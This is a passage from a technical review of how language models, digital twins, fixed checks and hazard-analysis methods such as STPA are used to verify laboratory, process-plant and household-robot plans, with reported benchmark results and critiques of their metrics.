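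Only five of the 20 combinations reached a fully correct plan within three rounds of refinement. These were all four that used GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.1 with several agents and constrained prompts. Three of the five needed no repair and the other two needed two rounds. Those two have scores of 0.67 and 0.80, which suggests that the table shows their plans before the repairs. In several of the unsuccessful combinations, the plans got worse over the rounds as the models added redundant steps, raised volumes to impractical levels or changed correct actions.

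Hsu and colleagues give no F1 scores for Cell Painting, where a biologist reviewed the plans. They report that single agents often left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order, while the multi-agent design produced a consistent plan. Dividing the work may well help more with long procedures, but it is hard to say how much without counts of the errors.

### From English steps to simulated robots

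Once the plan is ready, a model translates it into a file of robot commands, each naming a machine, an action and its settings. An instruction such as "seal the plate" becomes several commands, because the arm must first fetch the plate and carry it to the sealing machine. Argonne's laboratory control software, MADSci, checks that the file is complete and that each machine exists and can perform the action. CLAIRify's check was limited to roughly the same things.

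The same control software then runs the file on the digital twin, which the researchers built from 3D models of the machines. The run stops if objects collide unexpectedly, or if the arm reaches for a missing plate or has to move beyond its reach. The twin returns a description of the problem in English, and the model revises the file. This repeats until a run finishes without an error.

Hsu and colleagues tested the translation step for PCR with the same five models and a smaller one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The correct file has 18 commands, and only GPT-5 produced it at the first attempt. The other five models all left out the commands to open the thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, and the plate reader, which measures the glow, before putting the plate in. If their files had been run, the arm would have driven the plate into a closed machine.

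| Model | F1 score of first file | Simulator runs until one passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 3, but one step still missing |

A run ends at the first collision, so the twin reported only one closed machine at a time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected both mistakes after the first error message, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the reported one and needed another run to find the other.

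Flash-Lite's file passed the simulator even though it lacked a command to peel the seal off the plate before the reading. The arm can move a sealed plate, so the omission caused no collision. A researcher noticed it, and the model corrected the file when told. For Cell Painting, all six models wrote a correct file on the first attempt. Its robot movements were simpler, as most of the difficulty lay in the liquid handling.

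To test whether the simulator was necessary, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check its own commands without it. They gave the model a flawed plan that put two plates in the plate reader at once. It detected the conflict and changed the commands to move one plate to a transfer station. On a second review, it found that this plate now blocked the station and moved it again. It then declared the file ready, although the arm would still have pushed plates into closed machines and held some plates at the wrong angle.

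This experiment shows that text review can miss physical errors, but it tested only one model reviewing one plan of its own. A separate reviewer might have done better, and a fixed rule could require the robot to open a machine before loading it. The wrong angles are stronger evidence for simulation because detecting them requires knowing the machines' shapes and positions.

The researchers then ran a PCR protocol from PRISM on real robots, with no human help between steps. The wells containing DNA glowed, the control wells did not, and the readings were consistent with those a scientist got by hand. This is good evidence that the system can work, but one procedure is too few to estimate how often an approved plan would fail. Hsu and colleagues checked Cell Painting only on the computer and with an expert, because their laboratory had no automated plate washer or suitable microscope.

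### Recovering from faults in a process plant

A simulator can also test emergency changes to equipment that is already running. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, describe a system for process plants, where a blocked pipe or failing pump may require a quick change of plan. It works as follows:

1. A conventional monitoring program detects and identifies the fault.
2. A planning agent chooses a safe operating state from a map of the states that the plant allows.
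3. An action agent proposes changes to valves, pumps or setpoints, which are the target values for quantities such as temperature.
4. A digital twin simulates the plant with both the fault and the proposed changes.
5. A program applies fixed checks to the result and either approves the changes or returns the reasons for refusal.

The checks cover interlocks, operating limits and dynamics. An interlock is a rule that blocks an action under unsafe conditions, such as starting a pump when its outlet is shut. The dynamic checks test whether the plant recovers quickly enough, whether its temperature or level overshoots, and whether the valves can move as fast as the plan requires. Only the planning and action agents need a language model, and neither can overrule the checks. If no proposal passes in time, a separate safety system takes over. ChemConsensus, in contrast, approved a plan when its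 program found no usable objection.

Vyas and colleagues tested the system on two simulated plants: a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket and a unit that mixes liquids from several tanks. They used two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and ran each fault ten times with each model.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10/10 | 10/10 |
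| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Mixing unit: clogging | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing unit: sensor fault | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor: fouling | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck closed | 10/10 | 4/10 |

On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 fault runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. The published totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 appear to include ten runs without a fault. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Runs took 33 to 52 seconds on average, fast enough for many slow industrial processes but not for emergencies that develop in milliseconds.

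One of the reactor faults was fouling, in which deposits build up and slow the removal of heat, so the temperature keeps rising even with the cooling valve fully open. In one successful recovery, the approved change reduced the flow of reactants into the vessel. The reaction then gave off less heat, and the plant kept running at a lower output.

For the reactor, a run counted as a failure if the system used all five repair attempts and handed control to the fallback. This is closer to an unnecessary hold than to a false approval, because the checks had stopped the bad proposals. The study gives no rate of false approvals. It could hardly have measured one, because the plant was also simulated, and any hazard missing from the model would have been missing from the test too.

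Repeated feedback did not always help. With the weakened pump in the mixing unit, nine of GPT-4o-mini's ten runs needed correction, and only four of those recovered. The action agent kept switching on the main pump although the chosen state did not require it. On this plant, neither model left out a pump or valve that it needed to switch on. The agents used a database that lists the equipment for each operating state, which probably prevented the omissions common in other kinds of generated plans.

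### Hazards outside the model

*Safe-SDL* provides a compact way to describe fixed safety checks. Let *x* be the state of the laboratory, a list of quantities such as temperatures, pressures and robot positions. Each safety rule is a function *c* of that state, and the state is acceptable if

*c*₁(*x*) ≤ 0, *c*₂(*x*) ≤ 0, …, *c*ₘ(*x*) ≤ 0

For a limit of 80 °C, for example, the function would be the temperature minus 80. The simulator has to test these conditions along the whole path, because a vessel could overheat briefly and cool down again. But if *x* does not include the concentration of a toxic gas, no rule can limit it, so a plan that releases the gas can pass them all.

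*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes VERID, a system that simulates every block of commands before the robots run it. The simulator tracks liquid volumes, pipette tips, lids and dimensions. It rejected a plan to lower eight tips into a trough together because they spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent changed the plan to mix the liquid with seven tips and leave the eighth dry. Even a simple liquid, however, can behave in ways that the simulation leaves out.

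In the real run, the channel with the dry tip gave readings 28% to 47% lower than the others and looked faulty. The agent designed a follow-up test, which showed that this channel was the accurate one. The other seven tips had picked up a film of dye during mixing, which added 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre dose. The simulator did not model the film, so it accepted a repair that solved the geometric problem but spoiled the measurements.

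*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a safety agent proposes hazardous situations and simulates them in a digital twin. In one scenario, a robot finger pressed against an obstructed drawer. The simulated force after one second was 7.0 newtons with a force sensor set to stop the arm, and 20.1 newtons without it. Bai and colleagues do not report how many real hazards the agent found or missed. They note that the collision checks cover only the shapes in the model and that chemical hazards need further checks.

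Developers can extend a twin when they know what to add. In a study by Bai and colleagues on a separate chemistry platform, an agent measured how liquid moved through the tubing and used the results to predict new runs. In 12 tests lasting five to ten minutes each, the liquid arrived within 1.4 seconds of the predicted time. Developers can also write rules for known chemical dangers. VERID's design includes checks that reject hazardous combinations of reagents, but the published experiments did not test these checks because they used only food dye and water. Unknown dangers are harder to cover, and Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their twin can test responses only to faults that someone has already modelled.

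*Safe-SDL* says that a language model recommending a combination of chemicals may overlook problems such as toxic by-products. PRISM's twin would not detect them either, because it does not simulate chemical reactions. If a plan told the robot to add acid to bleach, which releases chlorine gas, the simulated arm could make the transfer without hitting anything, and the run would end without an error.

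## Robot task plans: a judge for the steps and a red team for the assumptions

A plan for a robot in a home or a space habitat can contain wrong steps, or it can rely on a model of the world that omits a hazard, as PRISM's simulator omitted chemistry. Two designs from 2025 each address one of these faults. In a judge-and-planner loop, one language model marks bad steps and another edits the plan. In human-robot red teaming, people and software agents question the assumptions behind a task and add what they find to the robot's model of the world.

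### Marking steps to remove or add

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested the loop on TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out by controlling a simulated robot. The people sometimes picked up irrelevant objects or tried to switch off appliances that were not on. The researchers wanted to remove these mistakes from the records so that robots could learn from better examples. The loop therefore reviewed human plans, though it could also review a model's.

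The reviewer, which they call the judge, receives the goal and the list of actions as text, without images or a simulator.

1. The reviewer comments on each action and marks it for removal if it is redundant or contradicts the goal or an earlier action.
2. It adds a note about any action that is missing.
3. The planner edits the list to match.
4. The reviewer reads the new list. The loop ends when it has no objections, or after five rounds.

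The test used 100 recorded sessions covering 15 kinds of task and 1,408 actions. Human annotators labelled the errors. Recall is the share of those errors that the reviewer marked, and precision is the share of its marks that were correct. Each of the four models also served as planner, so the figures for the loop are ranges over four pairings.

| Reviewer | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, loop | Precision, loop |
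|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% | not tested | not tested |

Hariharan and colleagues summarise this as up to 90% recall and 100% precision, but no single reviewer achieved both. When o4-mini found 90% of the errors, a fifth of the actions it marked as errors were sound. DeepSeek-R1 almost never marked a sound action, but it missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance of recall and precision. Repeating the review raised recall by 5.5 percentage points on average, but it did not help DeepSeek-R1 and it lowered o4-mini's precision. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the language models and the fixed rules.

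One of the published examples shows how a reviewer can damage a correct plan. The goal was to set the dinner table.

| Action | Reviewer's mark | Annotator's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up plate | | |
| Place on dining table | | |
| Pick up plate | REMOVE | Wrongly marked |
| Place on dining table | | This is a second plate |

The text calls both objects "Plate", so the reviewer probably read the third action as picking up the plate the robot had just put down. If the planner deletes that action, the robot has nothing to place in the fourth action, and the table is one plate short. The reviewer in *PerceptTwin* (2026) sees the simulated state of the room before and after the plan runs, which should make it clear that there are two plates.

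Most plans settled quickly. After one round 62% needed no further changes, after two rounds 89%, and after three 96.5%. But a plan settles when the reviewer stops objecting, and errors may remain. The mathematical argument in the study overlooks this. It assumes that each round reduces the expected number of errors by at least a fixed proportion δ:

expected errors after a round ≤ (1 − δ) × expected errors before it, with δ > 0

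If the reviewer reports no problems while errors remain, the planner changes nothing and the number of errors stays the same. The assumption therefore fails for any reviewer that consistently misses certain errors, as these reviewers did when the robot picked up objects long before it needed them.

Precision and recall also measure agreement with the annotators, not harm avoided. Picking up a remote control while cooking counts as one error, and so would leaving the stove on. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that the labels involve subjective judgement. They also define the best plan as the shortest one that achieves the goal, but many safety steps don't contribute to the goal. For example, a fitter can replace a pump seal without venting the casing first, so a reviewer asking whether each step is necessary might mark the venting for removal. If the annotators had applied the same standard,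 that mark would count as correct.

Recall for single errors also does not give the false approval rate for whole plans. If a plan had five errors and the reviewer had an independent 90% chance of finding each, the reviewer would miss at least one error in 41% of such plans.

### Temporal logic and the order of steps

A designer who knows that one step must come before another can state this as a rule. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the dominant language for specifying what such agents must and must not do. The version that most plan checkers use has three main operators:

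- G *p*: *p* is true at every step from now on.
- F *p*: *p* is true at some step, now or later.
- *p* U *q*: *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, and *q* does become true.

*SafeMind* (2025), a study of safety risks in household robots, gives the example of opening a pressure cooker before releasing the pressure. The pump procedure contained the same fault. A rule against it would be

(not *flange open*) U (*pressure released*)

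This means the flange must stay closed until someone has released the pressure. A conventional program can check a plan against the rule by tracking both facts through the steps. It would reject the original procedure, which opened the flange first, and also the version that closed the valves first, which still has no step to release the pressure. The program can catch this omission only because the rule's author had already thought of pressure.

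*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses temporal logic to guide a language model's judgement. A model translates the task description into a formula, and a program checks the formula's grammar. A reviewer then examines each action together with its neighbours, usually up to five on either side. It can keep, move or delete the action, or insert a missing prerequisite. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea has two pouring steps but no step for adding tea. The reviewer deletes the second pouring step and inserts a step for adding a tea bag.

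The logic has little influence in this design. For "Heat water, add tea, serve", the published formula is

F(*heat water*) and F(*add tea*) and F(*serve*)

This formula requires all three actions but doesn't specify their order, so a plan that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. The reviewer also receives only the basic statements in the formula, such as "heat water", so any order in the formula is lost.

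The experiment supports the same conclusion. Grigorev and colleagues took household plans written by a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, had Claude repair them, and compared the results with reference plans.

| Average errors per plan | Missing actions | Extra actions | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| After review without temporal logic | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |
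| After review with temporal logic | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |

Review reduced order errors by 43%, but almost all of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the logic. The number of missing actions hardly changed, even though finding missing prerequisites was one of the system's main purposes. The count of order errors is also crude because it compares the two plans position by position. If a plan lacks only its first action, every later action counts as out of order.

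Temporal logic is more useful when a program applies the rules itself. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked robot plans this way on 91 long household tasks. Plans from GPT-5.5 satisfied the safety rules in 89.9% of cases and those from Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.9%. When simulated robots carried out the models' actions on the full set of tasks, only 67.3% and 55.0% of the runs, respectively, were safe. The tasks differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but some hazards appear only during movement. For example, a plan may include putting down a phone without specifying how far from the water.

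Zhan and colleagues also asked models to translate safety rules from English into temporal logic. The formulas differed in meaning from the reference in 28.4% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 23.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. A checker that relied on these translations would often enforce the wrong rule, so someone should check each formula before use. *SAGE* (2026) avoids translation with a hand-written checker for a fixed vocabulary of actions.

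### Questioning the robot's model of the world

All of these checks depend on which facts the plan or the rules mention. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) tried to add to those facts before any planning began. They start with a model of the states the world can be in and the actions that change them. A red team questions the model and a blue team improves it. The three levels of questioning are numbered 2 to 4 because they follow an older scale for computer red teams, in which levels 0 and 1 describe single agents.

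- Level 2 asks what could happen. A program lists each state, each action possible in it and the state that would follow. The blue team decides which of these events to allow, prevent or prepare for.
- Level 3 asks what each action takes for granted: that the robot can meet its preconditions, and that it will have its intended effect. The blue team may add a check or a backup plan.
- Level 4 asks what the model leaves out. The questions can be general, such as whether independent sources list known failures in the field.

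A round covers all three levels, and the team stops when it judges the remaining factors to be negligible.

Suppose a maintenance robot's model includes the pump's valves and flange but not its pressure. At Level 2, the program would list opening the flange while the valves are open, and the team could forbid it. At Level 3, it would list the possibility that a valve has not closed fully. Neither list would include trapped pressure, because the program builds both from what is in the model, though reading them might make someone think of it. Level 4 is more likely to reveal this hazard, because a question about known failures could lead the team to check accident records.

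The lists can also grow very long. A model with ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible states, and 20 actions bring the total to as many as 20,480 combinations of state and action. Sheetz and colleagues therefore want people to set priorities, as well as make the moral judgements about human safety.

In their study, the red team was mainly a chatbot with scripted questions, and the blue team was ChatGPT and one of the researchers. No robot took part in the questioning. ChatGPT proposed all the new states and actions, but it often struggled to turn its suggestions into usable changes, so the researcher narrowed the suggestions to between two and five at each level.

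The team ran five rounds in each of eight settings, including a lunar habitat, house cleaning and a nuclear attack based on a film. The researchers then gave the resulting models to a conventional planning program, with 50 tasks per setting. Each task began with a random selection of failures that the researchers had identified using outside documents, which makes the test fairer than if they had thought of the failures themselves. With the models from all rounds pooled, the program found a plan for 350 of the 400 tasks (87.5%), ranging from 32 of 50 for the nuclear attack to 50 of 50 for home repairs. However, these results show only that the plans work within the models.

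In a longer trial with a team of robots on Mars, each level of questioning improved planning, but success stopped rising after about six rounds. By then the suggestions had begun to repeat, either because the model may have already contained everything necessary or because ChatGPT may have been unable to generate new ones.

Finally, the researchers used the exercise's output to train a simple statistical model that chooses a response when a robot detects a hazard. They tried it on two NASA robots. iMETRO had to store samples as if in a lunar habitat. It abandoned the task when a person entered its workspace, and it asked for help when a sample fell out of reach. Valkyrie, a humanoid robot, had to hand over tools as if in a home. It slowed down when someone walked past, and it asked for supervision when it might hit a table.

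iMETRO responded properly in all seven of its trials and Valkyrie in three of five. Both failures occurred because Valkyrie's vision software, which relied partly on colour, missed the hazard under the lighting conditions. Sheetz and colleagues report no trials of the same robots without the training, so it is unclear how much the red teaming changed their behaviour.

### Where the missing facts come from

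The judge-and-planner loop can partly make up for an incomplete list of facts, because its judge can use general knowledge to add a missing action. A different prompt could have it look for hazards too. But the judge doesn't carry over what it notices in one plan to the next. Once a red team includes pressure in the robot's model, every later plan that involves opening a joint can take it into account. An engineer could then write the temporal rule for releasing pressure, and a program could apply it to each new plan with very little computation. None of these studies tested that combination.

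It is less clear that extending the list requires people. In the NASA study, a language model generated the new states and actions, and the human participant was a researcher on the project rather than an independent specialist. The researchers did not try this without a person, and they propose recruiting outside experts for future work. A better model might need less help turning suggestions into usable changes. Deciding that the remaining hazards are negligible is harder to hand over to a model, because that decision sets how much risk other people will bear.

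A longer list also helps only if the robot can tell which of the listed facts are currently true. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a plan can pass verification while relying on incomplete facts or outdated perception. In its two failed trials, Valkyrie had a suitable response available, but its camera data did not indicate that the response was needed.

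## Hazard analyses: finding what a plan leaves out

The red team in the NASA study questioned its model of the world until the suggestions began to repeat. Safety engineers use more systematic methods, known together as hazard analysis, to find hazards that nobody has written down. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) defines a hazard as a condition that may contribute to a loss, such as an accident, under worst-case assumptions about the system and its surroundings.

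Many of these methods combine two lists, so that the analyst has to consider cases that no document mentions. One example is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes in four steps. A team of specialists agrees on the scope, divides the plant into parts, considers how each operating quantity could deviate from its intended value, and records the hazards, causes and remedies. To find the deviations, the team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with the operating quantities. Combining "no" with "flow", for instance, makes the team consider what happens if the cooling water stops, even if the plan was written on the assumption that it would be available.

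Early attempts to use language models for hazard analysis gave mixed results. Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that 64% of the responses in Diemert and Weber's study contained useful information. Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 identified. When Qi and colleagues (2025) tried four models on HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid.

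### Four questions about one valve

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) combines a list of commands with a list of four questions. Nancy Leveson developed it from the theory that most accidents in complex systems begin with unsafe interactions and poor control, and not with a broken part. The part of the method that matters here works as follows:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a burned fitter.
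2. List the hazards that could lead to them, such as hot water under pressure in a casing that someone is about to open.
3. Map the controllers, which are the people, programs or devices that give commands, and list every control action available to each.
4. Ask of each control action whether it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each dangerous case is an unsafe control action.
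5. Write a safety constraint to prevent each unsafe control action.

Suppose the pump from the earlier example has a vent valve, which lets water and pressure out of the casing into a drain. The procedure omits this valve, but an STPA analyst takes the control actions from the equipment drawing, so they find the valve and have to answer four questions about opening it.

| Question | Unsafe case |
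|---|---|
| What if the fitter does not open the vent? | Hot water stays under pressure between the closed valves and sprays out when the flange opens. |
| When would opening it be dangerous? | If the suction valve is still open, the system keeps pushing hot water out through the vent. |
| What if the fitter opens it at the wrong time? | If the flange is already loose, the water has escaped through the joint. |
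| What if the fitter leaves it open for too short or too long a time? | The casing has not fully drained, or the vent is still open when the pump restarts. |

The first answer identifies the hazard the plan left out, and the last identifies one that the obvious fix would introduce. If the planner adds a step to open the vent but none to close it, hot water will pour out when the fitter opens the valves in step 6. The analyst would then write constraints such as "the fitter shall keep the vent open until the pressure gauge reads zero, and close it before opening the suction valve".

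The result depends on the list of control actions. If the drawing omits the vent valve, the analyst has no reason to ask about it, although questions about closing the other valves might still reveal the trapped pressure. *ARGOS* (2026) raises a related objection for robots that take spoken or written instructions. An analysis that begins with a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", can't cover behaviour that depends on what a user asks for.

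### A program that stops the model from skipping questions

STPA is slow, since even ten control actions lead to 40 questions. A language model can answer them quickly but may skip some. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prevents this. The model proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and control actions in its own words. A conventional program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and question, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why the question does not apply. Each unsafe control action also gets a slot for a constraint.

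Fixed checks then look for faults such as vague words ("adequate", "timely"), standards not on a reference list and missing confidence levels. If any errors remain, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

The researchers also had the tool analyse itself, treating the language model, the fixed checks and the engineer as controllers. They published these coverage figures for the analysis by Claude Opus 4.8:

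| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazards linked to at least one unsafe control action | 15 of 15 |
| Slots filled with an unsafe control action | 156 of 156 |
| Unsafe control actions linked to a hazard | 156 of 156 |
| Unsafe control actions with a constraint | 156 of 156 |
| Constraints with a measurable condition | 156 of 156 |
| Constraints citing a verified reference | 118 of 156 |

Tetteh and colleagues describe the chain from losses to constraints as "closed by construction". The program creates the slots and requires an entry in each, so complete coverage follows from the design, as they acknowledge. The figure they report is

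slots filled ÷ slots created

but a safety engineer wants to know

hazards found ÷ all hazards present

Siddique points out that nobody can verify the second figure before a system is in use, because some failures are discovered only through accidents. Statistical methods can at best estimate how many faults remain. If the model omits a controller or a control action, the program creates no slots for it and coverage stays at 100%. Tetteh and colleagues treat the 15 linked hazards as real evidence of completeness because the program does not guarantee the links. However, the same model wrote both the hazards and the unsafe control actions, so a hazard missing from both lists would not lower the score.

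The model also never marked a slot "not applicable", which is suspicious. For example, one of the tool's control actions is to distribute the report, and it is hard to see how anyone could keep doing that for too long. A model that lists a danger in all 156 slots may be writing something plausible for each one whether or not the danger is real.

The researchers also used the self-analysis to try to show that their eight rules for governing such tools, including one to log every call to the model, follow from an STPA of the tool. Two Claude models together mentioned all eight rules in their analyses, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mentioned three. But all four models had the rules in their prompts, and seven of the rules included an instruction to raise a matching unsafe control action. Runs without any rules in the prompt provide better evidence. In those, the two GPT models mentioned an average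 of 4.7 of the eight rules, compared with 3.0 with the full set of instructions.

### How results vary between models and runs

Tetteh and colleagues also tested five models on an automatic emergency brake for cars, a drug infusion pump and a landing system for drones. The table gives averages over the three systems.

| Model | Unsafe control actions | Themes mentioned, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 182.7 | 11.7 |
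| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.7 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3 | 5.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 produced four times as many unsafe control actions as GPT-4o. Each control action has only four slots for unsafe control actions, so Claude must have proposed an average of at least 46 control actions per system. Much of the gap therefore probably arose while the models were working freely, before the program began enforcing the questions. A longer list is not always better, because several entries may describe the same danger. The "themes" are principles of good analysis, such as giving a way to verify each constraint, rather than hazards, and a keyword search is used to judge whether the text reflects them.

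The lists of losses show more clearly what a short analysis can miss. For the emergency brake, the lists from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all included harm from unneeded braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. Llama's list of seven losses included collisions in general but not unneeded braking. The question about when a command is dangerous to give might still have led Llama to this hazard later, which is a point in favour of the fixed questions.

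Each model was fairly consistent from run to run. The researchers ran four of the models three times on each system with different random seeds. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation in the number of unsafe control actions was at most 12% of the mean. The exception was DeepSeek on the drone, at 23.6%. Gemini gave the same number every time. This consistency makes the results easier to reproduce, but a consistent model can also miss the same hazard in every run.

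To check the keyword search, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether the analyses reflected each principle. They compared 270 of its judgements with the search results using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, this corresponds to agreement on about 70% of the judgements. Across five versions of the instructions, the keyword search found 12 or 13 of the 21 themes each time, while GPT-4o found between 5 and 21. At least one of the two methods must often be wrong, but we can't tell which without scores from human safety experts. Tetteh and colleagues call the lack of such scores their most important gap.

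The study gives firmer support for detailed instructions. The researchers wrote 20 requests meant to provoke bad analysis, such as inventing a safety standard or dropping one of the four questions. Adding 21 task-specific rules to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. With general principles about being helpful, harmless and honest, the average was 1.05. The researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, so the gain may be smaller by other people's standards.

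### Learning from past accidents at Oak Ridge

A model's general knowledge may not include the hazards of a particular site. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that searches accident records for them. The system is meant for high-risk work at US Department of Energy sites and draws on 65,107 safety documents from 1990 to 2024.

1. One agent summarises the scope and tasks of a work plan.
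2. Another searches the records for similar work.
3. A third lists possible failures with their causes and effects.
4. Further agents compare hazards with the controls meant to contain them, and match the proposed remedies to site policies.
5. A final agent reports relevant past events, missing hazards and missing controls, and an expert reviews the report.

Das and colleagues tested the search on five work plans and had people judge the relevance of the results. Of the first five documents returned for each plan, 92% were relevant with the full search and 68% with a plain search by meaning. Using only the plan's title gave 88%, which is one fewer relevant document out of 25 than the full search. Recall was 24%. The maximum possible was about 26%, because each plan had about 19 relevant documents and only the first five results were counted.

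GPT-4 then rated 20 finished reports from 1 to 5. The average was 5.0 for accuracy but 3.0 for completeness, and some site-specific risks were missing. The completeness score is weak evidence because GPT-4 compared each report with the work plan, which would not list hazards its writer had overlooked. The study does not measure what share of the real hazards the system found.

*REFSafE* (Das, Elgedawy and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same team, bases every risk assessment on retrieved evidence and cites its sources. That should prevent invented hazards, but it could also exclude a real hazard that has never caused a recorded accident. ChemConsensus, the committee that reviewed synthesis plans, had a similar weakness because its program discarded objections that lacked a valid reference.

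The Oak Ridge researchers also tested whether agents identify hazards better by discussing them. In *Enhancing Operational Safety via Agentic Dialogue Hazard Identification Analysis* (Das, Elgedawy and colleagues, 2026), they used 213 of the laboratory's work orders and a master list of hazards. Given a description of the job, the agents had to choose the hazards that applied. The baseline was a single prompt, and there were three alternatives:

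- a debate, in which agents challenge each other's choices
- a constructive discussion
- a debate with settings chosen by an evolutionary search, which tries many combinations and builds on the most successful

Debate had a higher F1 score than the single prompt with both GPT-4.1 and the smaller open model GPT-OSS 20B, and the gain with the open model was statistically significant. With GPT-4.1, discussion found the largest share of the hazards, and tuned debate had a higher F1 score than ordinary debate. The evolutionary search selected three rounds between a thorough proposer and a strict critic, with a high limit on the number of hazards proposed.

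The agents could choose only from the master list, so these results show how well they recognize known hazards. That is still useful, because a planner can easily forget a familiar hazard. But the scores depend on how complete the reference answers are. An agent would have lost points for finding a hazard that the planner had overlooked and nobody had added to the record.

### Recognising hazards in a laboratory

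Laboratory benchmarks use reference answers too, but some also compare models with people. LabSafety Bench (2024), an early one, has 3,128 test items on laboratory safety. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) added tests from a robot's point of view and checks of whether models would refuse unsafe instructions, both of which LabSafety Bench lacked. They recorded 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, using cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists.

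Thirty-three models took a test of 1,439 multiple-choice questions about these scenes. In a more open-ended test, the models had to name the unsafe conditions and the types of hazard these created, then write a safe plan. People with relevant training took the same tests.

| | Multiple choice | Hazard types found | Named hazard types that were correct | Serious risks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
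| Humans | 92.0% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 60.8% | 26.4% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.2% | 36.4% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 47.0% | 38.0% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 28.5% | 27.5% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.2 found the largest share of the hazard types, but about three quarters of those it named were not in the reference answers. Some of these may have been real hazards that the annotators missed, but that probably explains only part of the gap, because people working from the same scenes mostly agreed with the reference. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had the same multiple-choice scores, yet Claude found many more of the hazard types, so multiple-choice tests are a poor way to choose a reviewer.

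Some of the errors were visual, and these would matter less for a reviewer of written procedures. For example, the models often overlooked glassware and other transparent objects. Newer models have also come out since the test.

The study also gives a reason to distrust high scores from an AI judge. GPT-4o scored the plans on whether they were workable and safe, and gave GPT-5.2's plans 86.6% and the humans' plans 88.4%. But only 50.0% of GPT-5.2's plans matched the experts' plans, compared with 85.4% of the humans'. A plan can differ from the expert's and still be safe, but Sun and colleagues attribute much of the gap between GPT-5.2's score and its match rate to the judge's leniency. An AI judge also gave HARNESS its perfect score for accuracy.

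### Whether AI drafts narrow what people look for

All of these tools leave the final decision to people, on the assumption that an expert who reads the AI's list will add what is missing. Siddique argues that the list itself makes this harder, an effect he calls the competence shadow. He describes four causes and gives each an illustrative value:

- The draft sets the categories, which makes hazards outside them harder to think of. The reviewer can still reach 80% of the possibilities.
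- Reviewers spend most of their time checking what is in the draft, with only 30% left for exploring.
- People doubt a hazard that the AI did not list, and keep only 70% of such findings.
- Managers see how quickly the AI works and cut the time for analysis to 60%.

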